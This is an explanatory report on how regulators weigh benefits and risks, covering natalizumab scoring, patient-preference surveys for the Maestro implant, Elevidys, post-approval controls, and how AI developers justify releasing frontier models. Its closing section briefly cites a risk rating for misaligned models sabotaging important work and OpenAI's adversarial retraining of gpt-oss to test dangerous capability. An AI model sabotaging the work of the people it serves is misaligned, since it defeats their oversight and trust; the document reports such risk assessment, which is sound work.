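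Weighted net benefit works when every outcome is a rate. Some benefits are not, such as taking a pill instead of an injection, and twice as much of a benefit is not always worth twice as much. Multi-criteria decision analysis can handle both. Analysts convert each treatment's result on each criterion to a score from 0 to 100, multiply the scores by weights that add up to 1, and sum them:

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

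The example below uses the 2006 figures for natalizumab and only two criteria. The analyst has to decide what counts as 0 and 100 on each scale, and the choices here are invented.

| Over 18 months | Natalizumab | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Relapses per patient | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| Relapse score (2 relapses = 0, none = 100) | 81 | 45 |
| PML cases per 1,000 patients | 1 | 0 |
| PML score (10 cases = 0, none = 100) | 90 | 100 |
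| Total with equal weights | 86 | 72 |

With equal weights, natalizumab scores higher, and it continues to do so until PML has more than about 78% of the total weight. At that point, avoiding 10 cases of PML counts 3.6 times as much as avoiding 2,000 relapses, so one case is as bad as about 730 relapses. This is the same break-even weight as before because, with straight-line scores, this method is the same as weighted net benefit, which IMI PROTECT's *What are the key messages?* describes as a special case that is arguably easier to explain.

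The scales can mislead people about what the weights mean. Suppose the analyst sets the zero score for PML at 100 cases per 1,000 instead of 10. Natalizumab's PML score rises from 90 to 99, and if the weights stay equal, each case now counts a tenth as much, even though nobody has changed their mind about how bad PML is. A weight such as "50% for safety" is therefore meaningless without the range it covers.

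The full model, described in IMI PROTECT's *MCDA (Deterministic)*, compared natalizumab with placebo and two older drugs, interferon beta-1a and glatiramer acetate. No trial had compared all four in the same patients. For most outcomes, according to IMI PROTECT's *BRAT Framework*, the analysts took the placebo group's results from natalizumab's trial and multiplied them by each drug's relative effect. This assumes that a drug's relative effect is the same in different groups of patients. The analysts also assumed that nobody on placebo would get PML.

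Natalizumab ranked above all three alternatives, and IMI PROTECT's *PrOACT-URL Framework* reports that it still did when the analysts varied PML's weight and incidence. Dierig and Nixon (2012), in *A Case Study Using the BRAT Framework for Benefit Risk Assessment*, caution that the work was meant to test methods, not to comment on any regulator's decision. The result still supports the drug's return in 2006, but only for the average patient and against the alternatives of the time. Health economists later compared natalizumab with fingolimod, a newer drug. In the risk group where natalizumab's long-term advantage was smallest, a 1.4-fold rise in the risk of PML would have erased that advantage.

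### Where the weights come from

A company that chooses its own weights can get almost any result it wants, so researchers usually ask patients for the weights. In *swing weighting*, patients imagine each outcome changing from the worst point on its scale to the best and judge how much each change matters compared with the others. The natalizumab model used this method, according to IMI PROTECT's *What are the lessons learned?*.

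A *discrete choice experiment* is less direct. Patients choose repeatedly between imaginary treatments, for example one that takes off 20 kg with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death and another that takes off 10 kg with a 1 in 10,000 risk. From these choices, statisticians estimate how much each feature matters to patients. If each extra kilogram lost adds 2 points to a treatment's appeal and each additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death subtracts 4, a patient would accept an additional 1 in 10,000 risk to lose another 2 kg.

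The best-known example in device regulation is an FDA-sponsored survey about weight-loss devices, published in 2015. It covered 540 US adults with a body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight for height) of at least 30. They came from an online panel designed to resemble the US population, and the researchers sampled across the whole BMI range, according to the FDA's 2016 guidance on patient preferences. Respondents chose between devices that differed in the amount of weight lost, how long it stayed off, improvement in related illnesses, risk of death, side effects, time in hospital, type of surgery and limits on diet.

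The researchers used the answers to build a tool that calculates the smallest weight loss a patient would accept for a given set of risks, or the highest risk of death they would accept for a given weight loss. For a device with a 0.01% risk of death, a risk-tolerant patient would want to lose about 10% of total body weight and keep it off for five years, and more cautious patients would want to lose more.

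Using one weight for everybody can be misleading. Other researchers asked 654 people seeking weight-loss surgery in Boston what risk of dying they would accept. The median was 0.1%, but the average was 6.7% because about a fifth would accept a risk of 10% or more. A regulator who used the average would approve operations that most of these people would refuse, while one who used the median would deny some of them an operation they wanted. The FDA survey therefore sorted patients by risk tolerance and estimated how many in each group would want a device.

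The answers also depend on wording. The FDA cites an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. More chose surgery when they heard that 90% of patients survive it than when they heard that 10% die. The agency recommends giving risks both ways and testing whether respondents understand them. Good survey design reduces the problem, but a weight from a survey still estimates only what people say they would do, and most of them have never faced the choice.

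### The Maestro device

The survey almost immediately played a part in the approval of the Maestro. This implant sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve, which carries signals of hunger and fullness between the stomach and the brain.

According to FDA's *MAESTRO Rechargeable System*, the main trial randomly assigned 162 people to the device and 77 to a sham operation with a dummy implant. Both groups received counselling on diet and exercise. The trial measured the share of excess weight lost, meaning weight above a BMI of 25.

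| Result at 12 months | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the sham group in excess weight lost | more than 10 points | 8.5 points (24.4% against 15.9%) |
| Patients who lost at least 20% of excess weight | 55% | 52.5% |
| Patients who lost at least 25% of excess weight | 45% | 38.3% |
| Serious harms from the device, its implantation or the therapy | less than 15% | 3.7% |

The first target was harder to meet than it looks because the whole confidence interval had to lie above 10 points. The interval ran from 3.1 to 13.9. In an earlier trial with a different version of the device, the two groups lost almost the same amount of weight.

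The FDA approved the Maestro in January 2015 anyway. The agency's announcement, reprinted as Nutrition Insight's *FDA approves first of kind device to treat obesity* (2015), cites an advisory panel, which found that the 18-month data supported lasting weight loss and agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA also considered the survey, which showed that a group of patients would accept the risks of such an implant for the weight loss it was likely to provide.

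Patients' views are relevant here because the 10-point margin was a judgement about how much weight loss matters. But this survey supports the Maestro less than it appears to. At an average BMI of about 41, excess weight is roughly 39% of body weight, so the people with the device lost about 9.5% of their total weight, close to the 10% that a risk-tolerant patient wanted in return for accepting a 0.01% risk of death. However, the sham group lost about 6% with counselling and a dummy implant, so the device itself accounts for only about 3%. That 3% is what should be weighed against the surgery, because patients could get counselling without an operation.

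Nobody in the trial died, but with only 162 people in the device group, the true risk of death could still have been as high as about 2%. The trial also could not show that the weight would stay off for five years, because it lasted 18 months. By 18 months, only 72% of the device group and 55% of the sham group still provided data.

The timing is also somewhat suspicious. The survey came out after the trial had missed its targets, and evidence that 8.5 points might be enough is much more convincing if it exists before the result. However, the FDA commissioned the survey for weight-loss devices in general, not to justify approving this one.

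Readers can check the arithmetic, but the survey's effect on the approval is unclear. *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, by RTI International, the research organisation that helped run the survey, says it is impossible to know how much weight the FDA gave the survey.

### Setting the standard of proof by disease

The methods so far weigh benefits and harms that a trial has measured. *Bayesian decision analysis* can address an earlier question, which is how strong the evidence must be before the FDA accepts that a drug works. The usual threshold gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. A stricter threshold stops more useless drugs but also rejects more good ones, and the method looks for the threshold with the lowest expected harm:

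expected harm = (chance the drug is useless × chance it passes anyway × harm of approving it) + (chance the drug works × chance it fails anyway × harm of rejecting it)

The following figures are for a case where half of all tested drugs work and a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a working drug at the usual threshold.

| Which mistake is worse? | Best threshold | Working drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
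| Rejecting a working drug, by 20 times | 24% | 0.6% |
| Neither | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Approving a useless drug, by 3 times | 2.5% | 10% |
| Approving a useless drug, by 10 times | 1.0% | 18% |

Under these assumptions, the usual 2.5% threshold is right only if approving a useless drug is three times as bad as rejecting one that works. The FDA applies much the same threshold to very different diseases, but that ratio can't be the same for all of them.

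Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat made this argument in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). They estimated the harm of leaving each disease untreated from US data on the death and disability it causes, and compared this with the harm of a useless drug's side effects. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best threshold was between about 24% and 28%, roughly ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual one was too lenient.

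The basic point is hard to dispute, since dying patients lose the most by waiting. But the figures depend heavily on the share of tested drugs that work. In the table's first row, if only one drug in ten works, the best threshold falls from 24% to about 8%. Using 24% in that case would be a serious mistake. Of 1,000 tested drugs, about 99 working ones and 219 useless ones would pass, so most of the drugs patients received would do nothing for them. This is a real concern for pancreatic cancer, where most candidate drugs have failed.

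A lenient threshold may also cause harm that the formula leaves out. Once a drug is on sale, patients are less willing to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, so a mistaken approval may go uncorrected for a long time. Regulators would use the method better if they chose a threshold for each disease before the trial, based on an honest estimate of the chance of success, and required a confirmatory trial to be under way by the time of approval.

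The FDA has shown some interest in this method. Its *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* lists research that includes papers on using the method to incorporate patients' preferences and to design trials of heart failure devices.

### When the FDA uses such models

The FDA's device centre has made more use of quantitative evidence on patients' views than its drug centre, which has taken a more qualitative approach, according to *Patient Preferences in Regulatory Benefit-Risk Assessments*. Even for devices, progress was slow at first. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* reported that only five completed marketing decisions had included preference data by 2020, and attributed this partly to uncertainty about how to design a suitable study.

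Some later uses were more straightforward than the one for the Maestro. Home dialysis, for instance, has rare but serious complications, so the FDA required a trained partner to be present. A company's survey found that some patients would accept the risk of doing it alone, and this informed the agency's decision to extend the device's indication to solo use. Only patients who accept the risk take it, and anyone who prefers to have a partner present can still have one.

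FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), first issued as a draft in September 2024, replaced the 2016 guidance on patient preferences on 30 March 2026. Submitting preference data is still voluntary and doesn't change the standards for approval. The guidance now covers a device's whole life, from early trials to enforcement after sale. Gebben, an FDA health economist, explains in a training module of the same name that the new guidance also adds more examples and an appendix on methods of analysis, which the agency doesn't intend as step-by-step instructions.

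For weight-loss devices, the FDA has also set out some of the trade-off in advance. In 2012 its reviewers proposed four levels of risk, with a higher weight-loss target for each level. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes guidance on weight-loss devices* reports that final guidance in March 2026 formalised this approach, with thresholds for effectiveness and a system for grading harms. A company can now know before its trial roughly how much benefit its device will need. Knowing this would have avoided much of the argument over the Maestro.

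For drugs, the FDA considers the written framework adequate in many cases, but says extra quantitative analysis may help when the trade-off is complex or the uncertainties are large or unexpected. A company might estimate long-term benefits that its trial was too short to measure, or combine benefits and harms using the weights patients give them. The agency advises companies to specify the analysis in advance and to submit enough detail for reviewers to check the results.

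The FDA will not let a model determine its decisions, because the result is only as reliable as the model's method, data and assumptions. A model also cannot make up for a poor development programme. The natalizumab calculations support this caution. In 2006 the arithmetic was correct, but the risk estimate rested on three cases. Nobody could yet tell which patients were at high risk, so an automatic rule would have treated all patients alike.

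These are good reasons not to follow a model blindly, but the FDA could still publish the break-even weight for a close decision and say whether it thinks the true weight is higher or lower. For lecanemab, it could have said whether it considered an average case of brain swelling worse than four points of decline.

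## Attaching conditions to an approval and revisiting it

The FDA often approves a risky product only on conditions. It would limit use of the implant with the 1% death rate to specially trained clinicians, and it let natalizumab return to the market only under a restricted programme. A condition can turn an unfavourable benefit-risk determination into a favourable one, but only if people comply with it.

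### Limits on the label

The simplest conditions are statements on the label. A narrower indication leaves out patients whose risk is too high for the benefit they can expect. The European approval of lecanemab, for example, leaves out people with two copies of ApoE4. A *contraindication* identifies people who should not use the product. A *boxed warning*, the FDA's most prominent warning, alerts doctors to a serious risk in patients who may still use it.

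US doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug outside its indication, so a narrow indication reduces other uses without preventing them. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that 21% of prescriptions for 160 common drugs were for uses the FDA had not approved. Most of those uses had little or no scientific support. A narrow indication probably works better for very expensive drugs, because insurers may refuse to pay for other uses.

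Doctors also overlook contraindications and boxed warnings. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, especially in people who took certain other medicines. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the warnings on the drug's label, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors about them. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley et al., 2000) compared prescriptions at three sites in the year before and the year after. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell from 26% to 24% at one site, from 30% to 28% at another and from 60% to 58% at the third. The manufacturer stopped selling cisapride in US pharmacies in 2000.

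### Controls on supply

When labelling isn't enough to manage a drug's risks, the FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of additional safety measures. Some programmes only inform doctors or patients. The strictest require prescribers to complete training and become certified, or patients to enrol and have regular tests.

Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, has one of the strict programmes. A pharmacy may dispense it to a woman who could become pregnant only after she has had a negative pregnancy test. In ISO 14971's terms, this rule is closer to a protective measure than to information for safety, because it works even if the doctor forgets the warning.

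A programme that certifies doctors without checking their prescriptions is weaker. Fast-acting fentanyl products, which treat sudden pain in cancer patients, can stop the breathing of people who are not used to opioids, so doctors had to pass a test on this risk before prescribing them. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products*, found that between 35% and 55% of patients who received them were not used to opioids. The FDA later required doctors to document each patient's opioid tolerance when they prescribed the drug.

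Often nobody knows whether a programme works. In 2013 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 49 of them and reported that the FDA had found only 7 were meeting all their goals. Nearly half of the companies' assessments lacked information the FDA had asked for.

A strict programme can also harm patients by keeping a useful drug from them. Clozapine helps many people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it occasionally destroys the white blood cells that fight infection. Pharmacies had to see recent blood test results before dispensing it, and patients could lose access because of missing paperwork. The FDA ended the programme in 2025 but still recommends the blood tests.

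### Studies after approval

The FDA can also require a company to study its product after approval. Such a study can show whether the original determination was right, but it doesn't protect the patients who use the product in the meantime.

These studies are often late. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) followed 614 studies that companies were required or had agreed to do when the FDA approved their drugs in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed only about half and had not started about a fifth. Some of the rest were on schedule, since a long study can take more than six years. But a company that hasn't started a study after five years cannot have considered it very important, and the FDA evidently gave it too little reason to start.

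### How problems come to light

Companies must report serious, unexpected adverse events to the FDA, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported, though the share was somewhat lower for serious ones.

The reports are still good at revealing rare, striking injuries that occur soon after treatment. When a child's liver fails weeks after an infusion, the doctor is likely to suspect the drug. Reports are much worse at revealing an increase in a common condition. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) raised the risk of heart attacks, but many of the older people who took it would have had heart attacks anyway. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, five years after approval, when a placebo-controlled trial showed the increased risk.

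Companies must also send the FDA periodic safety reports. They can use a format called the Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report, which covers new evidence about a drug's benefits as well as its risks. This is better than a list of injuries because a drug's benefit-risk balance can worsen without any new harm if the drug works less well than expected. The FDA says a company that learns of a potentially serious problem shouldn't wait for the next report.

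When new evidence warrants it, FDA reviewers can apply the Benefit-Risk Framework again, considering how doctors actually use the drug and which alternatives have appeared since approval. The agency may then tighten or relax the conditions by changing the label, requiring a study, or adding, changing or ending a REMS. Withdrawal of an approval is rare.

For devices, clause 10 of ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to actively collect information during production and after release. The sources include users, the people who install and maintain the device, suppliers, and public information about similar devices. The manufacturer must then check for new hazards, risks that are no longer acceptable, and changes in the state of the art. If it finds any, it must reopen the risk management file and consider whether to act on devices already sold.

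The invented insulin pump shows why counting complaints is not enough. The engineers predicted about 31 cases of ketoacidosis per 10,000 patient-years. If the true rate is 45, the break-even weight is about 2.6. That is below the panel's weight of three low-sugar episodes per case, so the overall residual risk is no longer acceptable. But if users report only half of those cases, the company will record about 22, and the pump will look safer than predicted. To find the true rate, the company would have to follow a sample of users and ask all of them what happened.

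### How often the FDA acts after approval

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) measured how often serious safety concerns emerge after approval. They studied all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in that decade, following them until February 2017, a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and the FDA's public safety communications.

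| After approval | Number |
|---|---|
| Products followed | 222 |
| Products with at least one safety event | 71 (32%) |
| Withdrawals | 3 |
| New boxed warnings | 61 |
| Safety communications | 59 |

A third of new drugs turned out to have a risk serious enough for the FDA to take one of these actions, but only about 1 in 70 left the market because of it. For most of the others, the FDA presumably still thought the benefits outweighed the risks, at least for some patients.

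The median time from approval to a product's first safety event was 4.2 years, so anyone who takes a drug in its first year on sale does so before most serious warnings have appeared.

Products with accelerated approval had about 2.2 times the rate of safety events of other products. This may be partly because the FDA approves them on less evidence, but they also treat more serious diseases, for which the FDA accepts riskier drugs. The study can't separate the two explanations. It also counts FDA actions rather than people harmed, so it would miss any risk that nobody noticed.

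### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that mostly affects boys. Patients' muscles lack dystrophin, a protein that keeps muscle cells intact. They gradually lose the ability to walk, and most die young. A single infusion delivers a modified virus carrying a gene for micro-dystrophin, a version of the protein about a third of the normal size.

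In June 2023 the FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval for boys aged 4 and 5 who could still walk, using micro-dystrophin in muscle as the surrogate. The therapy carries the gene for micro-dystrophin, so finding the protein in muscle shows that the gene reached the muscle and works, but not that the muscle is stronger. The agency's review teams did not recommend approval. Peter Marks, who then headed its centre for biological products, overruled them because he found the randomised data for this age group compelling. According to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Helped Across Accelerated Approval Finish Line*, any expansion to other patients would depend on a confirmatory trial called EMBARK.

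EMBARK compared Elevidys with a placebo in 125 boys aged 4 to 7. After a year, boys on Elevidys had improved by 0.65 points more on a 34-point scale of movement. This difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the trial missed its main endpoint. Sarepta, the manufacturer, pointed to secondary measures that looked better, such as how quickly boys could stand up.

In June 2024 the FDA expanded the approval anyway, to about 80% of Americans with the disease. It gave traditional approval for patients aged 4 or over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. BioPharma Dive reported that three review teams and two senior officials had recommended rejection. The reviewers argued that once the main test had failed, nobody could tell whether the secondary results were due to the drug or to chance. Marks found those results compelling and thought that even a small benefit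 would matter to patients. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, noted that the clinical review records that he was overriding the team.

The reviewers had the better argument. Elevidys had by then missed its main goal in two placebo-controlled trials, and its secondary results deserve the same caution as the favourable subgroup in aducanumab's failed trial. Extending the indication to patients who could not walk was even harder to justify, because EMBARK had not enrolled any. Those patients are usually older and heavier, and they receive more of the virus because the dose rises with weight.

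In the first half of 2025, two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. Both had entered hospital within two months of the infusion. The label had warned of liver injury from the start and recommended weekly liver tests. In June, while the FDA investigated, Sarepta stopped supplying the drug to patients who could not walk.

A 51-year-old in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same kind of virus, then became the third person to die of liver failure. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, and the company refused. Days later it agreed, citing the need for a good working relationship with the agency, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*. The FDA can legally suspend a product's licence, but it got a faster result here because the company needed its goodwill.

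On 28 July the FDA supported resuming Elevidys treatment for patients who could walk, having concluded that the death of an 8-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to the drug. The three deaths that had prompted the halt were all in people who could not walk, so it was reasonable to treat the two groups differently. The short halt for patients who could walk was also reasonable, since waiting a week does a patient very little harm in a disease that progresses over years. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* called the reversal a head-scratcher because the agency didn't address the three deaths.

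In November 2025 the FDA (2025) narrowed the indication for Elevidys to exclude patients who cannot walk and added a boxed warning about liver failure. Under the new label, patients should stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months after treatment. The FDA advises weekly liver tests for at least three months and weekly tests for heart damage for one month. Elevidys is contraindicated for patients with certain gene deletions and not recommended for those with existing liver impairment or a recent infection.

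### What the new studies can show

The FDA also required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year to assess the liver risk. Two hundred patients are too few to measure the risk of death. By November 2025, more than 1,100 people worldwide had received Elevidys, according to BioPharma Boardroom's *Sarepta Receives FDA Approval to Initiate Cohort 8 Evaluating Sirolimus With ELEVIDYS*. Two deaths among 1,100 people is a rate of about 1.8 per 1,000. At that rate, a study of 200 would have a 70% chance of seeing no deaths. Even if nobody died, the study could not rule out a risk as high as 1.5%. It can give a decent estimate of how often milder liver injury occurs, because that is more common.

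The average also combines patients who could walk with those who could not, and the difference between these groups led to the new label. If we assume that a fifth of the 1,100 could not walk, the death rate among them would be about 9 per 1,000.

Sarepta hopes to restore access for these patients by giving them sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, before and after the infusion. The patient organisation Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2026) reported in March that a study of about 25 patients was enrolling. If 1 in 100 such patients would die without sirolimus, and sirolimus did nothing, there would still be a 78% chance of no deaths among 25 patients. The study therefore has to use milder liver injury as a surrogate for liver failure. Sarepta planned to release results by the end of 2026, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta's DMD gene therapy staves off disease three years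 after treatment*.

Doctors also need to know which injured livers will fail. In *Learnings from Patient Mortality after Delandistrogene Moxeparvovec Administration* (2026), expert advisers recommended scans and blood tests for hidden liver disease before treatment, partly to find out whether such disease raises the risk. They also wanted more trials and more data from ordinary practice.

In late 2026 Elevidys remains approved for patients aged 4 or over who can walk. In August the FDA updated the label to include an authorised test for selecting patients with low levels of antibodies against the virus. Sarepta (2026) reported $98.1 million in second-quarter revenue from Elevidys, though *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) noted that sales had been declining.

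Whether Elevidys works is still in dispute. In January 2026 Sarepta announced favourable three-year results from EMBARK, but the boys on placebo had received Elevidys after the first year, so the company had to compare its patients with untreated boys outside the trial. Differences in the boys themselves, their families or their hospitals could explain some of the gap between the two groups.

### Can approval come early because it is reversible?

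Marks argued for expanding the approval on the grounds that waiting also harms patients. A better treatment might take years to arrive, and muscle that a boy loses in the meantime does not come back. Supporters of early approval often add that the FDA can correct a mistake later.

The response to the liver deaths partly supports this argument. Within months, Sarepta stopped treating the patients at highest risk, and the FDA narrowed the label before the end of the year.

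But liver failure was easy to notice. It is much harder to detect that a drug doesn't work, because nobody files an adverse event report when a boy with Duchenne gets worse. That is why the FDA needs a confirmatory trial. The trial for Elevidys, EMBARK, missed its main endpoint, and the agency still widened the approval. Being able to reverse an early approval is a poor defence of granting it if a failed trial doesn't lead to a reversal.

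Even when the FDA decides to reverse an approval, doing so can take years. In 2011 it gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a confirmatory trial in about 1,700 women found no benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested it, and the approval did not end until April 2023. Congress has made this process quicker for drugs with accelerated approval and has let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval.

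Reversing an approval also comes too late for patients who have already had a gene therapy, because they can't stop taking it as they could a pill. The infusion leaves most patients with antibodies against the virus that delivers the gene, which may prevent them from receiving a later gene therapy that uses a similar virus. Marks argued that boys should not have to wait for a better product, but a boy who takes Elevidys now may be unable to take the better product when it comes.

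How much these delays matter depends on how likely the drug is to work. Suppose a confirmatory trial takes three years. If the drug works, it saves 100 lives a year, and if it doesn't, its side effects kill 20 people a year. The table compares early approval with waiting for the trial.

| Expected lives saved by approving early (invented figures) | Useless drug withdrawn as soon as the trial ends | Useless drug withdrawn three years later |
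|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that the drug works | 120 | 90 |
| 20% chance that the drug works | 12 | −36 |

Early approval with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile even if withdrawal is slow. If the chance is 20%, early approval is barely worthwhile when withdrawal is immediate, and it leads to a loss of life when withdrawal takes three more years. A confirmatory trial that finishes late has the same effect as a slow withdrawal.

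Cancer drugs with accelerated approval have had roughly even odds of success, and some patients would have died if regulators had waited for every confirmatory trial. The general case for early approval is therefore good, but it is much weaker for a drug that has already failed a trial, because the failure makes it less likely that the drug works.

The FDA could make the promise to reverse early approvals more credible by giving them an expiry date. The European Union's conditional approvals for medicines already last only one year, and the company has to apply to renew them. A company with an unfinished trial therefore has to explain the delay every year to keep its product on sale, whereas in the United States the FDA has to start proceedings to remove the product.

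## How AI developers justify releasing models with known risks

Developers do not need a regulator's approval to release a frontier AI model in the United States or the European Union. They decide themselves, often knowing that the risks are serious. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors before selling shares to the public in November 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

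### Three arguments that are easy to confuse

A developer can argue that the remaining risk is low, for example because its tests show that the model can't help a novice make a biological weapon or that filters block dangerous answers. This is like showing that a medical device's risk meets the acceptance criteria, because neither argument weighs the risk against the benefit.

A developer can also argue that its *marginal risk* is low, meaning that its model adds little to the risk from systems other companies already offer. This may be true of every developer at once. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.2% if no such model is available and 1% if at least one is. If one company withdraws its model, attackers will use another, so each company's marginal risk is zero even though the five together have made an attack five times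 as likely.

Finally, a developer can argue that the benefits justify the risk. Only this argument is a benefit-risk determination, because proving that a model's risk is low doesn't show that the model is worth that risk. The FDA turned down the heart failure monitor for roughly this reason.

OpenAI used the first two arguments for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it published in August 2025. Its researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained version was still less capable than another OpenAI model that fell below the company's high-risk threshold, and it did not substantially exceed what other open models could do. These findings are useful, but they do not measure the benefits of gpt-oss.

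### What Anthropic promises

Until February 2026, Anthropic justified its releases by arguing that the remaining risk was low. It had committed to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not its competitors did the same. Version 3.0 of its policy on catastrophic risks ended that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, explains that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

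Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the old commitment. Each report must assess the remaining risk from each threat and the overall risk, and make a "risk-benefit determination", in which the company explains whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. None of the four revisions since version 3.0 lists a change to this requirement.

If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, analyse the benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

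The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must approve it too. This is a sensible safeguard because a company can easily justify its own actions by arguing that others are doing the same thing anyway.

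Anthropic must obtain outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand a review in any case, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision.

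The determination also covers the company's activities as a whole, not a particular model. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks but not of its benefits. A favourable determination therefore can't show that any one release was worthwhile. The FDA, by contrast, weighs the benefits and risks of each drug it approves.

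### Changing the threshold

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the cutoff date for the models covered in its second Risk Report. Roughly, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. The July revision clarifies that the second condition isn't met when AI tools merely offset a slowdown with other causes.

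Changing the criteria for a medical device this close to the results would look suspicious. Anthropic's explanation, that it wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration and has found this hard to define, is reasonable. The threshold could also still be met under the new wording. On 10 November the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The rule on outside review depends on whether a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, so the announcement may not make a review compulsory yet.

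### What the Risk Reports conclude

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* contains the first of these determinations, which is two sentences long. The company believes the risk from each of its main threats is low, though it adds that its work may speed up AI development elsewhere. It concludes that its development and release of models "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep it in a position to carry out "a number of potentially beneficial activities".

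Those activities include promoting especially beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt, and informing the world about AI. Anthropic counts only the benefits it adds beyond what the rest of the industry provides. This is the right comparison and a fairly strict one, because it excludes most of what people use Claude for, which they could also do with a competitor's model. But the harm Anthropic adds by speeding up its competitors should then be counted against those benefits, and the company says this harm is inherently difficult to quantify.

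The benefits are mostly unmeasured too. The only figures are a 70–75% discount for non-profits and a count of more than 10,000 scientists who used certain literature-search tools in the previous 28 days. These show that people use Claude but don't measure what they achieved with it. Anthropic expects the section on benefits to matter more if the risks rise.

The risks did rise, according to the ratings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises.

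| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models sabotaging important work | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Three of the four ratings got worse, but the company again concluded that it passed the cost-benefit test. It acknowledged that this could change as its models become more capable. The company stated no limit, so nobody can tell how much worse the ratings would have to get before it reached a different conclusion.

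The list of benefits was longer in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts about a dozen, including support for safety laws, research on models' character, cautious handling of a powerful model called Mythos Preview, and a refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons. His list contains no figures. He grants that several of these claims have merit but points out that Anthropic can't be objective about its own conclusion.

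Anthropic (2026) gives better numbers in a separate document, the 2026 Public Benefit Report, which describes its progress towards its charter. People defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, which used to take up to a day. The Ebola example has a comparator, though it measures time saved, not lives saved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that AI companies haven't yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

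### How low is "low"?

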